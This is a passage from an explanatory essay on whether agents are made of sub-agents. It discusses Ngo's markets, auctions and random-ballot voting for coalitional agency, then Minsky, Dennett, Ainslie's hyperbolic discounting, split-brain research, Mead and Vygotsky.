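The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. Suppose one sub-agent predicts that a run will take 30 minutes and another predicts 40, and the second is three times as confident. The average is (30 + 3 × 40)/4 = 37.5 minutes. But if the first sub-agent claims nine times its real confidence, the average falls to (9 × 30 + 3 × 40)/12 = 32.5 minutes, so a sub-agent can pull the average toward its own prediction by exaggerating its confidence.

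Ngo would use a prediction market instead. A sub-agent that puts the chance of rain at 70% will buy a 60-cent share that pays $1 if it rains, expecting to make 10 cents. A sub-agent that is often wrong will run out of money and lose its influence. Sub-agents can also profit from spotting inconsistencies. If shares in "no rain" cost 50 cents at the same time, a sub-agent can sell one of each for $1.10 and will only have to pay out $1. Garrabrant induction, a theory of reasoning under limited computing power, is a formal model of such a market.

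Markets work less well for choosing actions than for making predictions. A trader can profit by predicting any part of a complicated plan, but making the plan happen requires coordinating every part. A single plan needs control of many muscles at once, so Ngo suggests auctioning that control. In BRIA, a framework that Abram Demski and others developed, sub-agents bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive whatever reward it earns. A sub-agent that expects a reward of 10 would expect to lose 5 if it won with a bid of 15, so it has no reason to overbid. One reader objected that it might still do so to mislead the others and gain in the long run.

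A prediction market can't settle what the agent should value, because no later event shows who was right. For this, Ngo favours random-ballot voting, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord had proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. The agent draws one ballot at random, with each voter's chance proportional to their share, and adopts the option on it. If voters don't bargain, they have no reason to lie, because a ballot only matters if it is drawn.

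Random ballots also encourage voters to form coalitions. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 30% of the vote. Each has a favourite option worth 10 to them and nothing to the other, and a compromise is worth 7 to both. If they vote separately, each expects 0.3 × 10 = 3 from their combined share of the vote. If both vote for the compromise, each expects 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. They can then make a similar deal with another pair, forming a coalition of coalitions. One weakness Ngo mentions is that voters who expect to bargain will start with extreme positions to win more concessions.

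One can read the market's prices as the whole agent's beliefs and the chances of drawing each option as its goals. The agent can then judge a plan by how far its likely results differ from the vote. This would give the whole agent the same kind of beliefs and goals as its members, which is what Kulveit asked for.

Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that utility maximisers that bargained ideally over procedures would, in many cases, arrive at something like these markets, auctions and votes. His main evidence is the AI researcher Andrew Critch's finding that agents that merge while disagreeing about the future should bet their influence on their predictions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and she puts the chance of rain at 80% while he puts it at 20%, then after it rains her weight should be 0.8 and his 0.2. This looks a lot like a prediction market, but it isn't evidence that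 bargaining would lead to auctions or random ballots.

### Should the members merge completely?

The most common objection is that competent agents won't stop at a coalition. Like John and David, they will want a deal on the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. But these are exactly the deals that a single utility maximiser would choose. Plotting Alice's expected utility against Bob's for every possible deal gives a region without dents, because they can reach any point on the line between two deals by tossing a suitably biased coin. At each point on the region's outer edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights for a sum of the two utilities that is maximised at that point. These weights determine the deal where the edge is curved, but where it is flat, as with linear cakes, a coin toss may be needed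 as well.

Ngo answers with the example of a marriage. If each spouse is responsible for some decisions and they can't always consult each other, some of their choices will clash, so they aren't on the frontier. They could reach it if one spouse made every decision and took account of the other's wishes. But few people would accept this, because a spouse with complete power would no longer have any reason to consider the other's wishes. Ngo thinks countries put up with the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason. In his view, a theory of rational merging should cover only the arrangements that agents can build without giving anyone that much power.

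Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, suggested a way to create the missing trust and credited the idea to Tim Freeman. Alice and Bob could supervise together as a successor is built, check that it runs the program they agreed on, give it all their resources, and shut down. Neither would have to trust the other after that.

Ngo replied that Alice and Bob can write a joint successor only if their own programs contain explicit utility functions to combine. If they are neural networks that nobody can interpret, they don't know what to put in the successor. Even explicit utility functions leave room for threats. Alice could claim that going without cake makes her very angry, then modify herself to make this true before anyone inspects her. Defenders of joint construction suggested that Bob could work out her real utility function from records of her training, or that both could find ways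 to let others inspect their internals. Ngo doubts the first idea because an agent as intelligent as Bob may be as good at hiding its goals as he is at finding them.

The discussion led Ngo to think that agents' ability to merge depends more on having simple, visible goals than on maximising expected utility. Companies can merge fairly easily because their main goal, making money for shareholders, is easy to state. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because each country's messy interests had been reduced to those of its ruling family. So Ngo's best reply to the argument from the frontier is more convincing for complicated agents than for simple ones, which may merge completely.

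Another critic doubted that coalitions are needed, since a single agent could decide to listen to others and act as their coalition would want. Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the idea of a company because individuals could make separate contracts with each other. But companies are a useful unit of analysis, and some events inside them, such as fights over personnel policy, are hard to understand by looking at each contract separately.

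### Can a coalition last?

Sub-agents have no courts to enforce their agreements. In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo admits that later versions of an agent will feel strong pressure to break promises made by earlier, less intelligent ones. He hopes that many agents would keep those promises anyway, because someone who breaks her past self's promises can't expect her future self to keep hers. A less intelligent sub-agent could then retain some influence it secured early on, as Ngo's childhood goals still influence what he does.

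Ngo also sees a danger in consulting too many sub-agents. The economist Robin Hanson has described how organisations decay when the boundaries between their departments break down, and giving every sub-agent a say in every decision could cause the same decay. Ngo suggests clear boundaries between the sub-agents' responsibilities, or occasional reorganisation, although sub-agents may not trust a reorganisation from above.

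Critics think coalitions may also collapse into rule by one member. Sub-agents that bargain as Nash described could choose a leader at random, and the result would be an ordinary utility maximiser. Ngo replied that this is a very bad deal. In the ballot example, if Alice and Bob were the only voters, a random leader would give each an expected utility of 5, while the compromise gives each 7. But the reply depends on a good compromise being available. When they share cakes that they value linearly, a random leader gives each five cakes on average, the same as an equal split.

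A coalition could also stop being one if its members became too closely integrated. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small, specialised animals that cannot live alone. One of Ngo's critics argued that an outside observer can treat it as a single ordinary agent, because its members have become more like gears than negotiators. On this view, strong selection turns sub-agents into working parts, much as McShea thinks it did to the cells of complex bodies.

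### Is there a special scale?

Several critics doubt that one theory can fit every scale. Evolution aligns the interests of one animal's parts much more closely than those of two animals in the same group. Size also matters in human groups, since a village where everyone knows everyone can do without the bureaucracy that a country needs. One critic suggested that selection sets the scale of an agent. Companies can plan ten years ahead if no competitor could bankrupt them sooner, and ants cooperate with the rest of their colony because selection acts on colonies. He noted that this wouldn't explain how millions of unrelated people manage to run a country.

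A theory can apply at every scale without treating all scales alike, just as game theory applies to both chess and poker. For instance, Kulveit doesn't assume that higher levels are more powerful, and gives the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but not much. Within the theory, selection at one level could then help explain why the members' goals agree so closely at that level.

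It is harder to explain how the lowest levels could bargain. *Coalitional agency* assumes that sub-agents understand their situation and protect their own interests, and Ngo says this becomes less plausible at lower levels. A part of the brain that detects edges probably can't deliberately misreport its confidence. If so, a prediction market isn't needed to discourage this, and a simple average of such parts' reports would do. The theory would then fit people, companies and perhaps a person's larger motives, but not every scale.

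### What has been proved

Ngo calls his proposal vague and tentative, and his hypothesis is unproven. The three mechanisms might not stay incentive-compatible when combined. For example, a sub-agent might deliberately lose money in the prediction market to make its own plan look more promising in the auction.

Some formal work has followed. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent every agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, as active inference does. An agent's behaviour is a random draw from its distribution, and its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They compare two ways of combining agents with weights β_i that add up to 1:

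Linear pool: P(o) = Σ β_i P_i(o)

Logarithmic pool: P(o) = (1/Z) × Π P_i(o)^β_i

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The linear pool amounts to picking one member at random and letting it decide. In the logarithmic pool, an outcome gets a low probability if any member gives it a very low one, so each member has something like a veto.

Lee and his colleagues proved that joining a linear pool can never make some members better off without making others worse off. The same is true of two agents with different distributions in a logarithmic pool if there are only two possible outcomes, but with three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose Alice gives pizza a probability of 89.9%, curry 10% and sushi 0.1%, while Bob gives pizza the same probability but swaps curry and sushi. With equal weights, the pools compare as follows:

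| | Pizza | Curry | Sushi | Expected welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | −0.33 |
| Linear pool | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.56 |
| Logarithmic pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | −0.20 |

Both gain from the logarithmic pool because it nearly rules out the dish that each of them hates. But this assumes that Alice, when alone, chooses at random from her distribution. If she ate pizza every day instead, her welfare would be log 0.899, or about −0.11, and she would have no reason to join Bob.

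The model does well on Kulveit's first requirement, since a pool of agents is another distribution and can join a larger pool. Replacing a member with sub-agents that pool to the same distribution doesn't change the larger pool. The model also allows some conflict between levels, because Lee and colleagues proved that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own sub-agents loses. But the members have no strategies and can't lie, and the weights come from outside, so the model leaves out the bargaining that Ngo wanted to add to active inference. The model also can't show that any particular agent is a coalition, because another of the theorems implies that one can split any distribution that gives every outcome some chance into as many different sub-agents as one likes.

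The result about linear pools is a problem for Ngo's random ballots, which also let one member decide at random unless the voters bargain first. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give another reason for doubt in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Like Kulveit, they count a group as an agent to the extent that treating it as one predicts its behaviour. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who disagreed about how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and then tried to predict each country's new level of pollution by treating the country as one agent with its own utility function. As a baseline, they predicted that nothing would change.

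Each country used one of three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which charges voters for the losses their votes impose on others, the prediction error was 95.0% lower than the baseline. When the countries chose the median of the levels their citizens wanted, it was 88.6% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it was 9.3% higher.

All three rules give citizens a reason to be honest about the level they want, so an incentive-compatible procedure doesn't always make it useful to treat a group as an agent. But the simulation is only a proof of concept, and its citizens couldn't bargain before the draw. Ngo expects bargaining to move voters towards compromises. If enough of them agreed on the same compromise, it would matter less whose ballot was drawn, and the group might become predictable as a single agent.

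## The view that the human mind is a society of parts

Ngo credits the broad idea of coalitional agency to Marvin Minsky, who set out his own version in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky claims less than the book's title suggests, because most members of his society are far too simple to form a coalition.

### Minsky's Builder

Minsky's best-known example is a child playing with blocks. In *The World of Blocks*, a chapter of the book, the child's mind contains an agent called Builder that makes towers. Builder can't do this alone, so it calls on Begin to choose a place for the tower, Add to put on another block, and End to decide when the tower is high enough. Adding a block is still too much for one agent, so Add calls on Find, Get and Put, which in turn need others such as See, Grasp and Move. Even the smaller jobs are difficult, since Move has to guide the arm without hitting the tower,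 and Find must not pick a block that is holding the tower up.

Minsky calls all of these "agents", but few of them are agents in the sense used here. In his *Prologue*, he says he will build a mind from little parts that are "each mindless by itself". Whenever an agent needs intelligence, he replaces it with a group of agents that do simpler things. Otherwise, he says, his theory would be like the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside.

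From the outside, Builder seems to know how to make towers, but inside it has only a few switches that turn other agents on and off, and no knowledge of towers. Minsky calls Builder an "agency" when it is seen from the outside and an "agent" when it is seen as a component. In the same way, a driver treats the steering wheel as an agency that turns the car, while a mechanic treats it as one agent among several, which turns a shaft that turns a gear. This is close to Dennett's choice between the intentional stance and the design stance, but Minsky's labels are confusing, since a sub-agent would have to be what he calls an agency. Not every agency would qualify, because people don't predict what a steering wheel will do by attributing desires to it.

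Minsky argues that a mind consists of many specialised processes. Someone who thinks that an agent needs parts but no sub-agents could accept nearly all of this. The parts look more like a society when they conflict. In Minsky's example, a process called Builder builds towers and its rival, Wrecker, knocks them down. Both work under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep for control of the child. He suggests that the longer Builder and Wrecker conflict, the weaker Play becomes against its own rivals, so the child may stop playing and go to eat. But a few switches could produce the same behaviour if each one weakened whenever the switches below it were in conflict.

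### Dennett and the little man in the head

Minsky checks whether his agents are intelligent because of the homunculus regress. Falandays and colleagues warned that a little person in the head would also need explaining, and that putting a second one inside the first would only raise the same question again.

Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, quotes the answer he had given thirty years earlier. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among homunculi such as evaluators, rememberers and overseers, each with a smaller job than the whole computer. The programmer then keeps dividing these into less clever homunculi until the only ones left have jobs a machine can do, such as picking the larger of two numbers. For example, an overseer who must find the best of eight chess moves can give their scores to a clerk who compares two numbers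 at a time. The clerk needs only seven comparisons and no knowledge of chess, so a simple circuit can replace him.

The regress ends because each level needs less intelligence than the one above, but the upper levels could still contain agents. Dennett told Big Think that a person's sub-agencies have their own agendas and information and, one might say, their own beliefs and desires. On this account, there are sub-agents near the top but none at the bottom, and the smallest agent has parts that could all be replaced by simple machines.

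By 2008, however, Dennett thought he had stopped the regress at least one step too early. He had compared the homunculi to a committee, which suggested an orderly bureaucracy. A computer is orderly in this way, since every circuit gets its electricity regardless of what the others do. Dennett now believed that neurons must compete for energy and raw materials, and that those that gain influence in their networks win. He thought most other cells in the body were more like sterile worker ants. Neurons still work as a team, unlike cancer cells, because they compete to stay active, not to multiply.

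If Dennett is right, agency doesn't shrink steadily from each level to the one below, as a gradualist would expect. A circuit of neurons that only compares two numbers might be less of an agent than the neurons in it. But he describes no experiment that could distinguish a neuron competing for influence from one whose connections get stronger with use. And even if neurons are agents, they want energy, so when the woman deciding whether to run at six in the morning wants to stay in bed, that desire doesn't belong to any of her neurons.

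### Ainslie's competing interests

The American psychiatrist George Ainslie's theory does treat her wish to stay in bed as a party with its own aims. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he describes a person as a population of interests that compete to control the person's behaviour. Each interest pursues a particular reward and survives because it sometimes gets that reward. Unlike the members of Wentworth's committee, the interests have no vetoes, so the one with the most valuable reward at the moment of choice wins.

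They keep competing because of how the value of a reward depends on delay. Ainslie thinks that people and other animals discount future rewards hyperbolically:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, k measures impatience and V is the reward's value at the moment of choice. Suppose a person is very impatient, with a k of 1 per day, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A reward of 50 now is worth 50 to her, and a reward of 100 in five days is worth 100/6, or 16.7, so she prefers the smaller reward. If both are 20 days further away, the smaller is worth 50/21, or 2.38, and the larger 100/26, or 3.85, so she prefers the larger. As the days pass, she continues to prefer the larger reward until four days before the smaller one is due, when both are worth 10. After that she prefers the smaller one.

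This can't happen if she discounts exponentially, so that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with every day of delay. If that proportion is 20%, the reward of 100 in five days is worth 32.8 to her now. Adding 20 days to both delays reduces both values by the same factor, so she prefers the smaller reward with or without the extra delay.

Someone who discounts hyperbolically has a reason to restrict her own future choices. The runner might put her alarm clock on the other side of the bedroom, because she knows in the evening what she will prefer in the morning. Ainslie found similar behavior in *Impulse control in pigeons* (1974). His pigeons got a small amount of food immediately if they pecked a lit key, and a larger amount later if they didn't. Most pecked on more than 95% of trials. He then added another key that the pigeons could peck earlier to stop the tempting key from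 lighting up. Three of the ten pigeons consistently pecked it.

The formula explains the result as the behavior of a single agent whose preferences change as a reward gets closer, though it is natural to say that the earlier pigeon outwitted the later one. When the first key is available, both rewards are still some way off and the larger one has the higher value, so the pigeon learns the peck that leads to it.

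### Personal rules as bargains

People don't always need an alarm clock on the other side of the room. They can also make rules, such as running every morning, and Ainslie explains rules by the effect of choosing several rewards together. Suppose the runner gets 60 from a morning in bed straight away and 100 from a run, but only on the following day. With k still at 1, the next four mornings have these values for her now:

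| Morning | Bed | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 50 |
| Tomorrow | 30 | 33.3 |
| Third day | 20 | 25 |
| Fourth day | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 125 | 128.3 |

She stays in bed if she considers only today, but runs if she chooses for all four mornings at once. Three mornings wouldn't be enough, since the totals would be 110 for staying in bed and 108.3 for running. With exponential discounting, bundling the mornings would make no difference, because whichever option was better today would be better on every other day too.

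Nothing forces her to keep the rule tomorrow, so it gives her a reason to run today only if she expects to keep it. Ainslie compares her successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by cheating but all do better if everyone cooperates. Today's runner gives up 10 by getting out of bed, in the hope that the runners of the next three mornings will do the same, which is worth 13.3 to her now. If she stays in bed, she has less reason to expect them to run. This would explain why people look for exceptions, such as rain, that let them break a rule once without expecting to break it again. It would also explain why many people find it easier to give up drinking altogether than to drink moderately, since there is less room to argue about what breaks the rule.

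But tomorrow's runner can't punish today's for staying in bed. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that today's choice may only be evidence about later choices, without influencing them. If so, it isn't obvious why the runner should give up a warm bed to get good news about herself. Ainslie can reply that her expectations do influence her later choices, because the rule is worth keeping only while she expects to keep it. Even so, the effect has to be large. In the example, today's run must raise the probability of each of the next three runs by at least 75 percentage points, because 0.75 × 13.3 is 10.

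In *Building blocks of self-control* (2003), Ainslie and John Monterosso tested bundling without relying on anyone's expectations. Rats chose between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one, and they chose the larger one more often when a single choice determined a series of three rewards. This supports the claim about bundling, but there was no bargain, because the experimenters held each rat to its choice.

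There is also some doubt about who is making the bargain. The runner's interests in sleep and fitness exist at the same time, but the bargain is between the runner on Tuesday and the runner on Wednesday. These are the same woman on different days, and neither is a part of her in the way that a sales department is part of a company. Ainslie's theory treats the wish to stay in bed as something that looks for excuses, which helps predict what people will say when they break their rules. But finding a good excuse takes memory, language and knowledge of the weather, and these belong to the whole woman. One could equally say that she briefly has the goal of staying in bed and uses all her intelligence to pursue it. Finding two valuations in one brain at the same moment would make it easier to choose between these descriptions.

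### One valuation system or two?

Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004) seemed to have found them. In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, they scanned the brains of 14 students who chose between gift certificates worth between $5 and $40. The more valuable certificate always came later, and the delays ranged from none to six weeks. The researchers were testing a model in which the value of a sequence of rewards u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on is

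U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

The factor δ discounts each period of delay equally, while β, which is less than 1, reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. McClure and his colleagues suspected that different parts of the brain produced the two kinds of discounting.

Some regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the certificates was available that day. The lateral prefrontal cortex and part of the parietal cortex were about equally active whatever the delay. When a student could have a certificate that day but chose to wait, these lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were more active relative to the first group. The researchers concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one.

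However, people usually value an immediate reward more, so the "impatient" regions might simply respond to value. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) tested this in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*. They offered people a choice between $20 immediately and a larger sum, up to $110, after a delay of six hours to 180 days. From each person's choices, they calculated how steeply that person discounted delayed rewards, and so how much each delayed sum was worth to them. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with this value. If these regions formed an impatient system, their activity should have fallen faster with delay than the person's choices implied, but it didn't.

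The same researchers reported in 2010 that people were about as impatient when the sooner reward was 60 days away as when it was immediate. This finding is a problem for both Ainslie's theory and the two-system model, which predict that people become more patient when every reward is distant.

There is better evidence for a separate mechanism that affects people's choices without changing how much they value the options. *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice* (Figner et al., 2010) reports that people chose immediate rewards more often after magnetic pulses briefly disrupted their left lateral prefrontal cortex, although they didn't rate those rewards as more attractive. So this region helps people act on a preference for waiting, but it could do so without having goals, as a brake helps a driver stop. To show that the region was a sub-agent, researchers would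 need evidence that it pursued delayed rewards in its own right, for instance by changing its methods when one failed.

Kable and Glimcher's result doesn't rule out sub-agents either. A market with many traders still has a single price for peppers, and a single value signal in the brain could likewise result from competition among sub-agents. A scanner also averages the activity of a huge number of neurons at each point, so it might miss the sub-agents. But the result removes what had looked like direct evidence of two sub-agents with different preferences, and a single agent whose preferences change can explain the remaining evidence.

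### Patients with a divided brain

Surgery is a more drastic way to look for parts of the mind. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres, to control severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

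In the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began to test each hemisphere separately after the operation. Patients could name an object in the right hand or a picture shown on the right. When the object was in the left hand or the picture was on the left, they often said that nothing was there, but could pick out the matching object with the left hand. One patient, Joe, saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't say why. He also learned to name digits shown on the left by guessing aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he said the correct number.

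This looks like two agents working together. But *Split-Brain*, a review of the field by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), mentions another possibility, that Joe knew the digit all along and the game helped him find the word for it. It also points out that split-brain patients behave quite normally in everyday life and report feeling unchanged. The hemispheres share a body, which can only do one thing at a time, and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks this need to act together makes someone one agent.

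Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged the classical account in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut, as scans confirmed. As in earlier work, the patients couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and could identify and locate it with accuracy well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in speech. The same was true of the answers they were most confident about. As The Psychologist explained, accuracy depended on which side the picture was on, but not on how the patient responded. Pinto and two co-authors defended a model of one conscious agent with split perception in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017).

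*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) replied that two agents could produce the same results. One hemisphere might move the eyes or a facial muscle slightly, and the other might learn to use the movement as a cue. Such a movement can signal where something is more easily than what it is. In one of Pinto's experiments, a patient could use the hand on the opposite side from a picture to indicate where it was, but couldn't identify it. Either hemisphere can also move either arm well enough to point, and some crude information may pass through deeper parts of the brain that surgeons leave intact.

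In their reply, Volz and colleagues mention a patient, LB, who could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left. He took longer to name higher digits and explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers stood out. His answers were correct even though his speaking hemisphere hadn't seen the digit, and only his slowness showed this. Pinto's team had found no significant difference in speed when patients pointed with either hand, but hadn't reported reaction times for spoken answers. Volz and colleagues also argue that signalling could have become very fast, because the patients had many years to practise.

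The reply also cites, as evidence of two streams of consciousness, patients who could remember two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, which people with intact brains couldn't do. Other patients searched for a target about twice as fast when the display was spread over both sides instead of confined to one. These results show that the hemispheres can work independently, but that doesn't require two agents. De Haan and colleagues note that when people with intact brains follow several moving objects, each hemisphere tracks the objects on its own side, and nobody takes this as evidence that two people are watching.

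A later study, *Visual integration across fixation*, tried to separate automatic processes from deliberate ones. It reports that a split-brain patient didn't automatically combine what was on the two sides, and didn't notice the failure, but could combine the two sides deliberately. This fits one agent with divided machinery, but it might also fit two agents that need time to exchange signals, since a deliberate answer gives them more time.

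### One centimetre of connection

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three people whose corpus callosum was completely cut with a man, BT, who had kept about one centimetre of it at the back. In one task, an experimenter touched one of the patient's fingers out of the patient's sight, and the patient had to indicate the same finger on either the same hand or the other one. The three with complete cuts got 36 of 38 trials right with the same hand, but only 7 of 41 with the other. BT got all 20 right.

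One of the three, TJ, said she felt nothing when an object was in her left hand, although that hand could indicate exactly where someone had touched it. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks, her right hand couldn't even arrange four of them in a square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then completed five of six patterns correctly. An observer could predict these results well by asking what each hemisphere knew, but not by asking what TJ knew.

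BT showed no sign of disconnection in any task. Bekir and colleagues had expected him to transfer only visual information, because the fibres he kept usually connect the visual areas. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* reports brain scans of the same group of patients. According to Volz, who worked on both studies, a complete cut severely disrupted the networks that span the two hemispheres, but these networks survived when less than a centimetre of the corpus callosum was left.

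Bekir and colleagues regard their results as evidence against Pinto's, because the three people with complete cuts generally did well on tasks that one hemisphere could do alone and badly on tasks where one needed information from the other. But these three had their operations only 6, 26 and 34 months before the tests, while Pinto's patients had lived with theirs for many years. Both sets of results could be right if the hemispheres slowly learn to signal to each other, or if the brain slowly makes better use of its remaining connections and becomes one agent again. BT had almost six years to recover, so time may explain part of the difference between him and the others.

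The number of trials was small too. Bekir and colleagues count a patient as disconnected if he performs above chance when one hemisphere can do a task alone and no better than chance when both are needed. One patient, NR, named three of the five objects in his left hand. He had a 20% chance of guessing each one, so his score narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058) and they recorded it as a failure. He also copied the block patterns perfectly with both hands. The touch task is much stronger evidence, especially for TJ, who was right on all 26 trials with the same hand and on 4 of 30 with the other.

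*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the university's announcement, says that even minimal connections can unify consciousness. The experiments measured whether information passed between the hemispheres, which is easier to establish than whether consciousness is unified. An agent needs information and goals but may not need consciousness, so the hemispheres could be two agents even if the question about consciousness has no answer.

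### How many agents before the operation?

The review by de Haan and colleagues, who included Pinto, Volz and others from both sides, concluded that the evidence couldn't yet show whether a split-brain patient is one conscious agent or two. They suggested asking patients to choose freely among four options and to show their choice by imagining something different for each one, so that scanners could read a choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two choices were unrelated, the case for a single agent would be much weaker, because this would show separate decisions as well as separate processing. If the choices usually matched, the result would be harder to interpret, since both hemispheres share a past and might have the same favourite.

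De Haan and colleagues mention philosophers who think a split-brain patient could have something like one and a half points of view, or contain two agents who share some of their experiences and decisions. Schechter (2017) observes in *Split brains* that most arguments against counting two minds rest on the patient seeming to be one person, and that people connect being one person with having one mind for social and moral reasons as well as conceptual ones.

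Even if the operation does leave two agents, it might create them by dividing one. Some people think instead that everyone has two agents in their head, and that the surgeon only stops them from talking to each other. But the two halves of a cut planarian can each grow into a complete worm, and nobody thinks that the original worm was two worms. BT's case fits the idea that the operation divides one agent, since it suggests that a narrow connection is enough for the hemispheres to work as one system, and an intact corpus callosum is far larger.

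The hemispheres are also not the kind of parts that Minsky or Ainslie describe. Each can recognise objects, remember them and understand at least some instructions, so neither is a simple process like Minsky's Find or a single desire like Ainslie's interest in staying in bed. Even if both were sub-agents, each would still be a complicated mind, and the question of whether it was made of smaller agents would remain.

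## The view that social organisation makes the self

While Minsky and Ainslie explain a mind by the parts inside it, the American philosopher George Herbert Mead began with the group that a child grows up in. His best-known book, *Mind, Self, and Society*, appeared after his death and was compiled from students' notes and unpublished manuscripts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*.

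Mead uses the word "self" more narrowly than Levin does. For Mead, a self can be an object to itself, meaning it can consider itself as it considers other people. A man running from an attacker may run quite intelligently without thinking of himself. He is still an agent, since he has a goal and uses information, but he doesn't need a self in Mead's sense to be one. Mead thought people become objects to themselves by adopting other people's attitudes towards them.

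### From play to games

In his 1925 article *The Genesis of the Self and Social Control*, Mead describes two stages. In the first, a child plays at being a parent, a grocer, a policeman or a pirate. When she scolds a doll in her mother's voice, she is practising her mother's response to a child. But her successive roles are unconnected. Mead thinks nobody can count on a small child, because what she is at one moment doesn't determine what she is at the next.

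The second stage is the organised game. A child who plays first base in baseball must be ready for throws from the catcher and the fielders, so she needs some idea of what all of them will do and what they expect of her. Their attitudes fit together because the game has rules and an aim. Mead calls a group's organised attitudes the "generalised other". As the child grows up, she joins larger groups, such as a political party or a whole community, and learns to judge her own conduct as their members would.

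Property works in the same way. A dog will fight for its bone, but a man who says "this is my property" is appealing to a response he shares with everyone else in his community. A buyer making an offer must have some sense of what would tempt him if he were the seller.

Mead saw no convincing evidence that ants or bees do anything like this. Their bodies differ according to their jobs, and these differences make their acts fit together without any insect having to anticipate what another will do. The cells of a tadpole's face seem to cooperate more like ants than like baseball players. Mead's theory is compatible with Levin's, because a body could pursue goals long before it had a self in Mead's sense, but it gives no reason to think that cells are agents.

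### The "I" and the "me"

A fielder who has just caught the ball knows what his teammates want and what will happen if he throws it to one of them. Mead calls this organised set of attitudes the "me". The "I" is the fielder's response to it. The response may be a brilliant throw or an error, and nobody knows which until he has thrown. He then remembers the throw, and it becomes part of the "me" he responds to next. Mead thinks conscious responsibility requires both, because the "me" presents the fielder with a duty and the "I" leaves open whether he will do it.

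Mead describes the "me" and the "I" as two phases of one process, not as two sub-agents, a conformist and a rebel. The "me" doesn't act, and the "I" is what the fielder does.

Mead comes closer to describing sub-agents when he says that a complete self consists of "elementary selves". People discuss politics with one friend and religion with another, and each elementary self reflects one part of their social life. The community they belong to usually unifies these selves, but they can separate. Mead mentions a professor of education who disappeared and later turned up in a logging camp, having forgotten much of his former life.

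Knowing the professor's aims would have helped little in predicting what the logger would do, so there is some reason to count them as two agents. There is much less reason to count two agents in a woman who swears with her friends but not with her parents, because she has one memory and one set of plans. But the professor and the logger took turns, so neither was part of the other or of a larger agent active at the time.

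### Conversation turned inward

Mead thinks a self needs language because a speaker hears what she is saying and can react to it as her listener would. Someone who starts to make an unpleasant remark may realise it is cruel and stop. She can also speak and react to herself silently, and Mead says that thought is this kind of inner conversation. He claims that nobody could think without taking the attitude of the generalised other.

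The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky developed a similar idea about children. He thought that they first talk to other people, then aloud to themselves while they work, and finally to themselves silently. *Thinking and Speech* (Vygotsky, 1934) argues that a thought changes as the speaker finds words for it, and is only "completed in the word".

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought children talked to themselves because they failed to take account of listeners, and he expected the habit to die out as they became more sociable. Vygotsky expected it to turn into inner speech. When he made children's tasks harder, for instance by leaving out a pencil they needed for a drawing, they talked to themselves almost twice as much. He also placed children among others who were deaf or spoke a foreign language. Most of them stopped talking to themselves, and the rest did it about an eighth as much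 as before. If Piaget were right, it shouldn't have mattered whether anyone could understand them. The result suggests that the children hadn't yet fully separated talking to themselves from talking to others.

Later studies support this sequence. Adam Winsler and Jack Naglieri (2003) tested 2,156 Americans aged 5 to 17 and found that older children talked aloud less while solving problems and more often reported talking to themselves silently. Jane Lidstone, Elizabeth Meins and Charles Fernyhough (2010) asked children aged 7 to 10 to plan their moves in a puzzle while repeating a word. They planned worse than when they tapped a foot, as one would expect if they normally planned partly in words.

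This is good evidence that speech turns inward and helps children plan, but not that thinking is impossible without it. A baby who pulls a cloth towards her to get the toy on top has solved a problem before she can name the toy. Vygotsky could accept this, because he believed thought and speech begin separately and join at about age two. Mead's claim is stronger and harder to defend.

### Adults with little inner speech

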